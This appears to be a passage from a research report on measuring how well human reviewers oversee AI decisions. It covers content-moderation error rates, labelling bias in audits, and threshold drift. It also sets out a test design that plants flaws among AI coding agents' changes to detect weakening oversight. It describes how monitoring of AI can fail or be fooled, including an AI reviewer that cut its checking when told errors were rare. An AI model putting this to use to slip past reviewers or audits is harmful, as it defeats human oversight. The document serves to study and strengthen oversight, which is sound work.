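The flaw rate depends on which decisions reach the moderator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of its actions against content that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. An auditor who checks a random sample of Facebook's actions should therefore find that about 9% were wrong. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts in one quarter of 2025. That figure is much lower mainly because it is a share of all posts, including those Meta took no action on.

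Appealed decisions contain more errors, because users choose which decisions to contest. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can then turn to an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. In cases where it could review the content, it disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). These figures include decisions by human moderators as well as AI.

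If we treat each share as the true flaw rate, the formula for the ideal threshold gives these results for a reviewer with a d' of 2.12 and equal stakes.

| Cases | Wrong decisions | Ideal catch rate | Ideal false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of Facebook's actions | 9% | 49% | 2% |
| Appeals to the platform | 30% | 75% | 7% |
| Independent review of removals | 52% | 86% | 15% |
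| Independent review of posts left up | 63% | 90% | 21% |

A moderator who moves from independent disputes about removals to random audits could thus have good reason to let the catch rate drop from 86% to 49%. The flaw rate can also change suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful actions.

The AI's selection also affects how difficult the moderator's cases are. Suppose half of the cases are easy, with a d' of 3, and half are hard, with a d' of 1. A moderator who favours neither answer catches 93% of the flaws in the easy cases and 69% in the hard ones, and the pooled results give a d' of 1.77. If the platform then lets the AI settle the easy cases alone, the moderator's d' in the monthly results drops to 1, even though the moderator has lost no skill.

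### Audits and the right answer

To measure precision, Meta samples content it has acted against, and people label each item again as violating or not. Sometimes two people label an item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that labellers make mistakes but that these typically don't affect the result.

When most removals are correct, even a few labelling mistakes can distort measured precision. If 95% of removals are correct and labellers misjudge 5% of the correct removals and 5% of the incorrect ones, measured precision will be 90.5%. Adding a second labeller and a tiebreaker would raise it to 94.3% if the labellers' mistakes were independent. The extra labels would not help if all three labellers misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.

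Labelling mistakes distort a moderator's measured sensitivity even more. Suppose the moderator catches 80% of wrong decisions and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the labels used to score the moderator's answers are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the moderator.

| Wrong AI decisions | Measured H | Measured F | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 12% | 1.79 | 0.30 |
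| 9% | 56% | 10% | 1.40 | 0.56 |

The moderator's true d' is 2.12 and true c is 0.22 in both rows. As the AI improves, a growing share of the decisions labelled as errors are actually correct. The moderator rightly approves most of these, but the audit counts each approval as a miss. A better AI can therefore make an unchanged moderator appear less sensitive and more inclined to approve.

The labels may also drift. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. A moderator who kept applying the old standard would have appeared to miss more violations when judged against the new labels.

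Meta's estimate for Facebook then fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But it had announced that it would use AI tools to measure violations in its next reports, so some of the fall could come from a change in labelling. If similar models moderate posts and label the samples, an audit may not reveal the errors they share.

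Platforms sometimes change their moderation rules. In March 2026, Meta announced a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" and moved some of its enforcement to a different policy. Any test post whose status depends on the old definition needs a new label, and results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Experts who apply the same written rules may still disagree. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, yet it disagreed with 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech. Users chose which decisions to appeal, so these cases were probably harder than most or more often decided wrongly. A reversal also does not prove that the first decision was wrong, because the centre's verdict is itself an expert opinion.

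Platforms can reduce these problems with a reference set, a collection of posts whose correct labels experts have agreed on. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes one, called a Golden Set, that Pinterest uses to judge both human moderators and language models. But if the experts gradually become stricter along with the moderators, the reference set won't reveal the drift. To check for this, a platform could ask experts to relabel old posts under the old rules without seeing the original labels.

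A platform can check whether a moderator's standard has shifted, without an agreed answer for each post, by showing the moderator the same posts twice, several months apart, and comparing the decisions. Some decisions will change by chance, especially on borderline posts, but chance should produce about as many changes in each direction. If a moderator switches from "remove" to "keep" on 20 posts and from "keep" to "remove" on only 5, the standard has probably moved. The comparison cannot show which standard was right, and a moderator who remembers the first decision may simply repeat it.

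Published error rates rarely describe human reviewers. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported to the EU on their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. For user posts, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall, which is the share of violations caught. Both figures can be correct if about 1% of the posts were violations, because an AI that removes almost nothing would then be right about 99% of the time. Trujillo and colleagues also found many inconsistencies in the platforms' reports, so the recall figure may partly reflect how YouTube counted.

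Facebook reported 96% precision in the same EU data, compared with 91% in Meta's later global report. The difference does not show a decline, because the EU figure covers automated systems and the global one covers most of Meta's enforcement, including decisions by people.

### What reversed appeals leave out

Reversed appeals reveal only errors that somebody contested. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that many people whose posts a platform wrongly removes never appeal, and that some groups appeal more than others. When a platform wrongly leaves a harmful post up, the error comes to light only if someone reports the post and then challenges the decision.

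Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly treated users appeal, as do 100 of the other 900. A perfect reviewer reverses 50 of the 150 appealed decisions, or 33%, and the other 50 errors remain unknown. If users lose faith in the process and only 25 of the wrongly treated ones appeal, the same reviewer reverses 25 of 125, or 20%. The rate falls only because fewer wrongly treated users appeal, though the drop could be mistaken for better moderation or a stricter reviewer.

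Davy gives an example of how hard these figures are to interpret. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta had wrongly removed more posts. This seems likely, though the same pattern would appear if reviewers had become more willing to restore posts. A random audit could distinguish the two explanations if its auditors applied a consistent standard.

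Procedural rules can inflate the number of reversals. Appeals Centre Europe decides in the user's favour by default if a platform doesn't supply the disputed content, and it did so in 7,378 of 10,285 decisions. Counting these defaults as errors would make the reversal rate 88% instead of 59%. The centre reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, and overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed.

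### When clear cases become rare

Baggage screeners report fewer targets when targets are rare, but people judging where a category ends may widen the category when its members become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For a randomly chosen half of the group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students' judgements did not change.

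The shift still occurred when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer or told them to answer consistently. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants reduced the shift but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

Two further experiments used judgements closer to moderation. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to count milder ones as threats. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students then rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

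Levari and colleagues did not calculate d' or c, because they saw no objectively correct answer to whether a face is threatening or a proposal acceptable. They used other people's average ratings to place the faces and proposals on a scale. The students' answers changed mainly in the middle of the range and hardly at the extremes. A lower threshold would produce this pattern, but so would borderline cases coming to look worse next to the milder ones around them.

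It is also uncertain how far the results apply to professional moderators. The participants were students working in a single session without a written definition of "threatening" or "unethical". A detailed policy might keep moderators' standards steady, as the fixed number may have done in the cybersecurity experiment, but many policies leave room for interpretation.

### Feedback and type of task

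Feedback could explain why rarity has opposite effects in visual search and in these experiments. Searchers can learn from feedback how rare targets are, but Levari and colleagues' participants received no feedback, so they may have judged each item against the ones they had just seen.

In the experiments with abnormal blood cells, rarity significantly raised thresholds only when people got feedback, which supports part of this explanation. Without feedback, however, the threshold did not clearly fall, whereas it apparently did for dots and faces, so the type of task probably matters too. A screener has to find an object that may be hidden, while someone judging a dot or a short proposal can see the whole item and only has to decide where the category ends.

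Moderation can involve searching, such as finding one illegal remark in an hour-long video, or judging where a boundary lies, such as deciding whether a rude joke counts as harassment. Moderators seldom learn whether a decision was right, so on borderline posts they may behave more like the students in Levari and colleagues' study than like baggage screeners.

If people widen a category as examples of it become rarer, an improving AI should make moderators reject more of its correct decisions. Among posts the AI has left up, violations become rare, so milder posts may start to look like violations. Among posts it has removed, harmless ones become rare, so minor violations may start to look harmless. In both cases the rare category is the AI's errors, and moderators would start to see errors in borderline decisions. If moderators instead approve more of the AI's decisions over time, something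 else must outweigh this effect, such as trust in the AI, feedback or lapses.

This kind of drift could hide the AI's improvement. Suppose 30% of the AI's decisions are wrong at first, and a moderator with a d' of 2.12 rejects 31% of all decisions. The AI improves until only 9% are wrong, but the moderator's threshold falls enough to keep the rejection rate at 31%. The moderator now catches 93% of the errors but also overturns 25% of the correct decisions, and the share of rejections that are justified falls from 77% to 27%. Levari and colleagues' results do not imply that the threshold would fall this far, but the example shows that a steady rejection rate is poor evidence that a moderator's threshold has not changed.

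### Training that only makes people suspicious

Platforms might train moderators to catch more errors, but research on fake news shows that such training can seem to work when it has only shifted the threshold. The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* teach players common techniques of misinformation, which is supposed to help them recognise it later. Earlier studies compared players' average ratings of news items before and after playing, or compared players' ratings with those of people who had not played.

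*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies. Participants had rated items on a scale, which made it possible to measure sensitivity without assuming that judgments of true and fake items varied equally. When the true and fake items were comparable, playing the games did not improve people's ability to tell them apart, but it did make people more likely to call any item false.

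For example, a person who calls 70% of fake items and 20% of true items fake has a d' of 1.37. If those figures rise to 80% and 30% after a game, d' is still 1.37. On a test with only fake items, the person would appear to have improved by ten percentage points, even though they now also call another 10% of true items fake.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that such a change in responses does not necessarily mean the threshold has moved. If a game makes all news seem less credible, the curves for true and false news both shift while the threshold stays where it was, and the measured c changes by the same amount as if the threshold had moved instead. Similarly, moderators who become more inclined to reject after training may demand less evidence of an error, or every decision may look more suspicious to them.

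*Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such games improve judgement or only increase scepticism. The content of the training may matter. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report that adding exercises with feedback helped people tell true items from false ones. That would be a gain in sensitivity, whereas the bursts of feedback for baggage screeners mainly lowered the threshold.

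### Moderators and AI labels over time

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how AI suggestions affect people's judgements of online content, but most test people only once. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI assistance to report illegal content. When the AI was wrong, people chose the applicable law more accurately with "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help them weigh the options themselves. This assistance slowed them down when the AI was right, and it did not reliably reduce excessive removals when the AI interpreted the law too broadly. The experiment measured only short-term behaviour, so it cannot show whether people would come to rely on the AI more or less with practice.

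*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) analysed how labels that mark images as AI-generated affect both sensitivity and response bias. The labels made people less likely to believe true posts with AI-generated images and did not improve rejection of false posts enough to make up for this, so sensitivity fell. People kept relying on the labels when some were wrong. But the participants were ordinary users judging whether posts were true, and the study did not follow them over time.

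None of these studies tracks working moderators for weeks or months and reports both d' and c. They also don't show how fatigue or long exposure to disturbing material affects either measure. This gap matters because a moderator who avoids looking closely at violent posts and one who has become used to them could have similar catch rates for different reasons.

The closest evidence of change over time comes from people who rate AI outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest. Raters working without AI help were 75.1% accurate in the first wave of the study and 82.7% accurate in the third. Showing raters evidence the AI had gathered had been the best form of help earlier, but by the third wave it no longer made a significant difference on the cases left to people. Showing them the AI's judgements and confidence made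 them less accurate.

These raters became more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether their sensitivity or their threshold changed. If half of the items had been flawed, a rise in d' from 1.36 to 1.88 with a neutral threshold would produce both accuracy figures. A constant d' of 1.88 with a fall in c from about 0.84 to 0 would produce the same figures, but the raters would then be more willing to report errors without being any better at recognising them.

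## A test that would separate the causes in a working team

None of the field studies of code review, agent approvals or moderation measured both catches and false rejections in the same people over several months. A team can do this itself if it adds test items with known answers to its normal work and re-examines a random sample of its past decisions. Suppose that 15 people review changes written by AI coding agents, that each handles ten changes a day, and that their manager wants to know whether they review differently in July than they did in January. The test could run as follows:

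1. Collect AI-written changes whose status is certain. Some are sound, and the rest contain one flaw each, graded as subtle, clear or glaring.
2. Split them into two sets of equal difficulty. Half of the team sees set A in January and set B in July, and the other half sees them in the reverse order.
3. Mix the items into the normal queue at random points in the day and at a constant rate. Block any planted flaw from reaching the product if a reviewer approves it.
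4. For every change, planted or real, record the decision, the reviewer's confidence, the time taken and how many changes the reviewer had already handled that day.
5. Re-examine the real changes that reviewers rejected and a random sample of those they approved. The people who do this should not know what the reviewer decided.
6. Estimate sensitivity, threshold and lapse rate for each reviewer in January and in July.

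The team must keep the rate of planted flaws constant because more frequent targets lower people's thresholds, as projected threats can do at airports. The team can tell a decline within the day from a lasting one by recording where each change falls in the day's reviews.

### Choosing the test items

The sound items should include some that look odd but work. Peh and colleagues similarly recommend that tests of people who use AI place true but surprising statements beside the false ones, so that candidates who distrust everything unusual do badly.

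To grade the flaws, the team can ask a few reviewers from outside the team to look for them and count how many find each one. Some flaws will prove unusable. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI's scores for teaching videos, after secretly changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers altered 34 scores but discarded 8, either because experts disagreed on the right score or because nobody could spot the error from the video alone.

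The experts caught 44% of the remaining errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d' of about 1.13 and a c of 0.72. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, so the test needs the same mix of difficulties in January and July.

The team can measure lapses with glaring flaws, since anyone who reads the change should notice them. If reviewers catch all *n* of them, the lapse rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. Peh and colleagues use this formula to put an upper bound on how often an AI could pass a test item on its own. Catching 29 out of 29 shows only that the lapse rate is below 10%, and 50 out of 50 that it is below 6%.

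Reviewers may also ask an AI to check the change for them, in which case the catch rate partly measures the AI. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A team should therefore run its planted flaws through the AI tools its reviewers use and make sure the set includes enough that the tools miss. Peh and colleagues calculate that a test needs three times as many items if the AI alone can pass each item half the time.

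### Curves from confidence ratings

An approve-or-reject decision gives the team one pair of rates, H and F. If reviewers instead say how sure they are, choosing between "surely flawed", "probably flawed", "probably sound" and "surely sound", the team can draw the line between rejection and approval in three places and calculate H and F for each. A graph of these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows how many extra false rejections a reviewer would have to accept to catch more flaws.

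The figures below are for a reviewer whose flawed curve is one and a half times as wide as the sound one.

| Answers counted as rejections | H | F | d' | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only "surely flawed" | 60% | 1.5% | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| "Surely flawed" and "probably flawed" | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| All except "surely sound" | 91% | 30% | 1.87 | 2.00 |

The same person reviewing the same changes can have a d' anywhere from 1.87 to 2.42, depending on where they set their threshold, so a rising threshold could hide a real loss of sensitivity.

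The team can see the problem in the ratings. Landy explains that converting the hit and false-alarm rates with the function z turns the ROC curve into a straight line, whose slope is the width of the curve for sound outputs divided by the width of the curve for flawed ones. The slope here is 0.67, which the team can use to calculate d_a, the measure recommended for baggage screening. It is 2.00 wherever the reviewer sets the threshold.

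Another summary is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never confuses the two. It was 0.77 in Dong and colleagues' study.

Unequal widths are common, at least in simple visual tasks. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a target. The curve for trials with a target was on average about one and a half times as wide as the curve for trials without one, and d' was 29% higher than d_a. d' exaggerated sensitivity most for people with high thresholds, so it would be most misleading in a team that had drifted towards approval.

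Miyoshi and colleagues also found that response times can replace confidence ratings, with quick answers counted as confident ones. The two methods gave similar values of d_a. Response times are less promising for code review, where a decision may be slow because the change is long. Reviewers may also speed up over the months, which would change both the measure and what it measures.

Confidence ratings help only if they tend to be higher for correct decisions. In the experiment on AI-written assertions, programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Ratings like these add almost no information beyond the approve-or-reject decision and can make d_a too low.

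### Correcting for unseen misses

Planted flaws may differ from real ones, so the team also needs to know how many real flaws its reviewers miss. It can re-examine every rejected change, because there are few, but only a sample of the approved ones. Suppose the reviewers rejected 100 real changes and approved 900, and the team re-examined a random 90 of the approvals.

| | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
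| Rejected, all 100 re-examined | 50 | 50 |
| Approved, 90 of 900 re-examined | 3 | 87 |
| Approved, estimate for all 900 | 30 | 870 |

The last row counts each audited approval ten times, because each approval had a one-in-ten chance of an audit. In general, an audited approval's weight is 1 divided by its chance of being audited. If the team audits every approved change to its payment system and one in 20 of the others, the weights are 1 and 20. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* applies the same rule to patients in an example. Doctors had checked 109 of 111 people with a certain pair of test results, so each of the 109 counts as 111/109, or about 1.02 people.

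| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 94% | 36% | 1.93 | −0.62 |
| With weights | 63% | 5.4% | 1.92 | 0.64 |

Leaving out the weights hardly affects d' in this example, but it makes reviewers who lean towards approval seem to lean towards rejection. It can also make their threshold seem to shift when it has not. If the team audited one approval in ten in January and one in five in July, the unweighted c would rise from −0.62 to −0.24 even though the reviewers had not changed.

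Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because doctors mostly verify the disease in patients who test positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warn that the corrected estimate is unstable when the check finds few misses. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, because the doctors found no missed cases among the women they checked. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

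The code example has the same weakness. Finding three flaws in 90 audited approvals is consistent with about 6 to 85 flaws in all 900, so the true catch rate could be between 37% and 89%. The estimate of the false rejection rate is much more precise. F stays between 5.3% and 5.8% across that whole range because most approved changes are sound. It therefore makes sense to estimate H mainly from planted flaws and F mainly from real work, and to use the audit to check that reviewers do not catch planted flaws far more often than real ones.

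The weights are correct only if the chance of an audit depends solely on things the team has recorded. Arifin and Yusof (2025) make this assumption for all the methods they compare in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. Choosing which approvals to audit at random satisfies this assumption. If auditors pick changes that look suspicious to them, they will find more flaws than a random sample contains, and the weights will multiply the excess.

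### Fitting the model

The team can now fit the S-shaped curve from the watch-keeping experiments, estimating a threshold, a noise level and a lapse rate for each reviewer in each period. They can reasonably assume that a code reviewer who lapses always approves, which leaves one fewer number to estimate.

Ten planted flaws a month are too few to fit a separate curve for each reviewer. A hierarchical model estimates all 15 reviewers together and assumes that their values cluster around a team average. The fewer decisions a reviewer has made, the more the model pulls their estimate toward that average. Each reviewer still has their own threshold in the model, because pooling data from reviewers with different thresholds makes d' too low.

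Before January, the team should test the model on simulated data. The team can generate decisions for 15 reviewers whose thresholds rise and 15 who lapse more often, then check whether the model identifies the right cause each time. If it doesn't, the team needs more items or a wider range of difficulty.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) reported sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) for five AI models that reviewed recommendations. More detailed accounts of how an assistant had reached its answer moved c towards rejection and left d' roughly level. The study did not test human reviewers.

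### How many items the test needs

The uncertainty in d' depends on the numbers of flawed and sound items, N_f and N_s. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, examines a standard approximation:

variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / (N_f × h²) + F(1 − F) / (N_s × f²)

Here h and f are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F). Suppose H is 0.70 and F is 0.05. MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates* lists a d' of 2.17 for these rates. The variance is then 1.74/N_f + 4.47/N_s. With 50 flawed and 1,000 sound items, it is 0.039, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.20.

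The team wants to compare two periods, so the error in each period's estimate of d' affects the result. The table shows the chance of detecting a fall of 0.5 in d' at the 5% significance level, with 1,000 sound items in each period.

| Flawed items per period | Standard error of d' | Chance of detecting a fall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 67% |
| 150 | 0.13 | 80% |
| 300 | 0.10 | 94% |

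Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which takes about 150 flawed items per period. This is a minimum, because the calculation treats all flaws as equally hard to spot, ignores lapses and assumes that every reviewer changes by the same amount.

Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.25, the team would need about 4,000 sound items and 600 flawed ones. With 1,000 sound items per period, no number of planted flaws would be enough, because the uncertainty in F alone is too large.

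The threshold (c) is easier to measure than sensitivity (d') because, by their formulas, the standard error of c is half that of d'. With 50 flawed items, a study has a 95% chance of detecting a rise of 0.5 in c but only a 43% chance of detecting an equal fall in d'. A small study that finds a shifted threshold but no significant loss of sensitivity may therefore have missed a real loss.

If planted flaws make up 4% of the work, reviewers must check 3,750 changes to see 150 of them. The team of 15 would get through these in 25 working days, but one reviewer would need 375. For code, the test can therefore show what happened to the team but very little about any one person. A moderator who checks 500 decisions a day would see 150 planted errors in less than eight days, so individual results are more realistic in moderation.

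Both periods should have the same number of items. Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had the same true d' but some people judged 20 items of each kind and others judged 80. The group with fewer items appeared significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. Miller found that the standard method for confidence intervals is quite accurate once there are about 50 to 100 items of each kind, although a very high d' requires more.

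### When the AI's errors change

The coding agent's developers will probably release a better model between January and July. If its remaining flaws are subtler, d' on real work will fall even if the reviewers haven't changed. Such model changes are the most serious obstacle to measuring drift over months.

The two sets of test items are the main defence, because the team fixes them before January and does not update them. Half of the reviewers see set A first and half see set B first, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot be mistaken for a change over time. Peh and colleagues treat any change of AI model as a new version of a test and link the versions through items common to both. A team that has to add new items in July can link the versions by reusing some of January's items, as long as no reviewer sees the same item twice.

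Fixed items show whether reviewers still find the kinds of flaw that appeared in January, but not how well they find the kinds that appear in July, and by then the items may look dated. So the team should also recruit a new group of comparison reviewers for each period, with similar skills but little experience of reviewing this agent's code. The table shows how d' would change under different explanations.

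| What happened | Regular reviewers, fixed items | Regular reviewers, current work | New recruits, current work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining flaws are harder | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| Regular reviewers lost sensitivity | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Both | Falls | Falls furthest | Falls |

New recruits should review the fixed items too. If July's recruits do worse on them than January's did, either the recruits differ or the items have aged, and a fall in the regular reviewers' performance is weaker evidence that the reviewers themselves have changed. The columns for current work are less precise than the one for fixed items because they depend on the few misses the audit finds.

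If the team is only beginning to review agent code, it can stagger the start by drawing lots to decide who begins in January, March or May. In July, everyone reviews the same agent's code, but the three groups have had six, four and two months of practice. A decline that depends on how long each person has been reviewing suggests that experience is the cause, while one that appears in everyone on the same date suggests that the cause is the agent or a change in the rules. Yu and colleagues' GitHub data could not separate these causes as cleanly.

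Harder flaws may also change the reviewers themselves, since someone who finds nothing for weeks may reasonably raise their threshold. In that case, c would rise on the fixed items as well, but the new recruits, who had not been through those weeks, would not show the same rise.

### Recognition, memory and consent

Reviewers will treat a planted item with special care if they can spot it, and asking an AI to make a mistake on purpose may give the item away. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why. They now use a program to insert the error after the model has replied.

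The team can check whether its planted flaws pass for real ones by showing 50 of each to colleagues outside the test and asking which are which. If the planted flaws do pass, the colleagues should be right about half the time. Flaws that pass this check may still be unrepresentative. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the errors planted in psychology papers compare with the errors such papers really contain, and the same doubt applies to code.

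A reviewer who remembers an item from January will catch it in July without having to find the flaw again, so nobody should see the same item twice. Reviewers also talk to each other, so if someone mentions a planted bug in the team's chat, the team should retire that item.

Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong but not that some of its scores were deliberate errors. Withholding this is harder to justify with employees, who have not volunteered for an experiment and may worry about their jobs. A team can tell its reviewers that it will include test items, without saying when or which, and ask for their agreement. The announcement will probably make people more careful for a while, so it should come several weeks before the January measurements. Otherwise, its fading effect will look like drift.

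Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Both are reasons to keep individual results from managers. A third is that ten planted flaws are too few to judge one person reliably.

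They suggest that a missed test item could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. This may be good practice, but it gives reviewers feedback, which can change their thresholds. A team that wants a clean comparison should hold back the results until July, unless it finds misses too dangerous to leave until then.

### Review time, overrides and requests for information

Mitchell and colleagues also propose signs of weakening oversight that can be checked without planted items. One is review time that shrinks while the approval rate stays the same, or that fails to grow as the work becomes more complex. Very short times are good evidence of lapses, because nobody can read a 2,000-line change in 20 seconds. Moderate reductions are ambiguous, since English mammogram readers sped up over a long session with no measurable loss of sensitivity. A long review time doesn't prove much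 either, because the reviewer may have been away while the change was open.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, and whether this declines over time or as the work becomes more complex. They read such a decline as growing acquiescence rather than better work by the agent, but the override rate falls whenever the approval rate rises, and a better agent could cause that too. The comparison by complexity is more useful, because complex changes probably contain more flaws. If a reviewer overrules the agent less often on complex changes than on simple ones in the same month, improvement in the agent is unlikely to be the reason.

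The last of these signs is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows why this could matter. It tested an AI reviewer that checked drafts about company accounts and could look up lines in the original statements. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. When the experimenters told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although 30% were, it made about seven fewer look-ups per draft.

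The experiment gives no direct evidence about people. If people behave similarly, a reviewer who requests less information will often catch fewer errors, but the drop in requests won't show whether the reviewer has become careless or has correctly learned that errors are rare. An experienced reviewer may also need to look up less.

A higher threshold also leads reviewers to miss flawed items, so if the team plants only flawed items, misses are not direct evidence of degraded judgement, although Mitchell and colleagues describe them that way. Review times, override rates and requests for information are easy enough to collect all year, so a team could use them to decide when the full test is worth running.

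The design also suits content moderation and agent approvals, with different sources of truth and different difficulties.

| | Source of truth | Measure of false rejections | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Planted bugs, audits of approved changes and verified later fixes | Rejections of changes that the team has checked and found sound | Each person reviews too few changes, and real bugs surface late |
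| Moderation | Posts that experts have labelled under a fixed version of the rules | Correct AI decisions that the moderator overturns | Experts disagree, and the rules and labels change |
| Agent approvals | Simulated dangerous commands that never run, and audits of approved actions | Refusals of commands known to be harmless, with the user's reason | Users refuse harmless commands out of preference, and prompts may hide what a command does |
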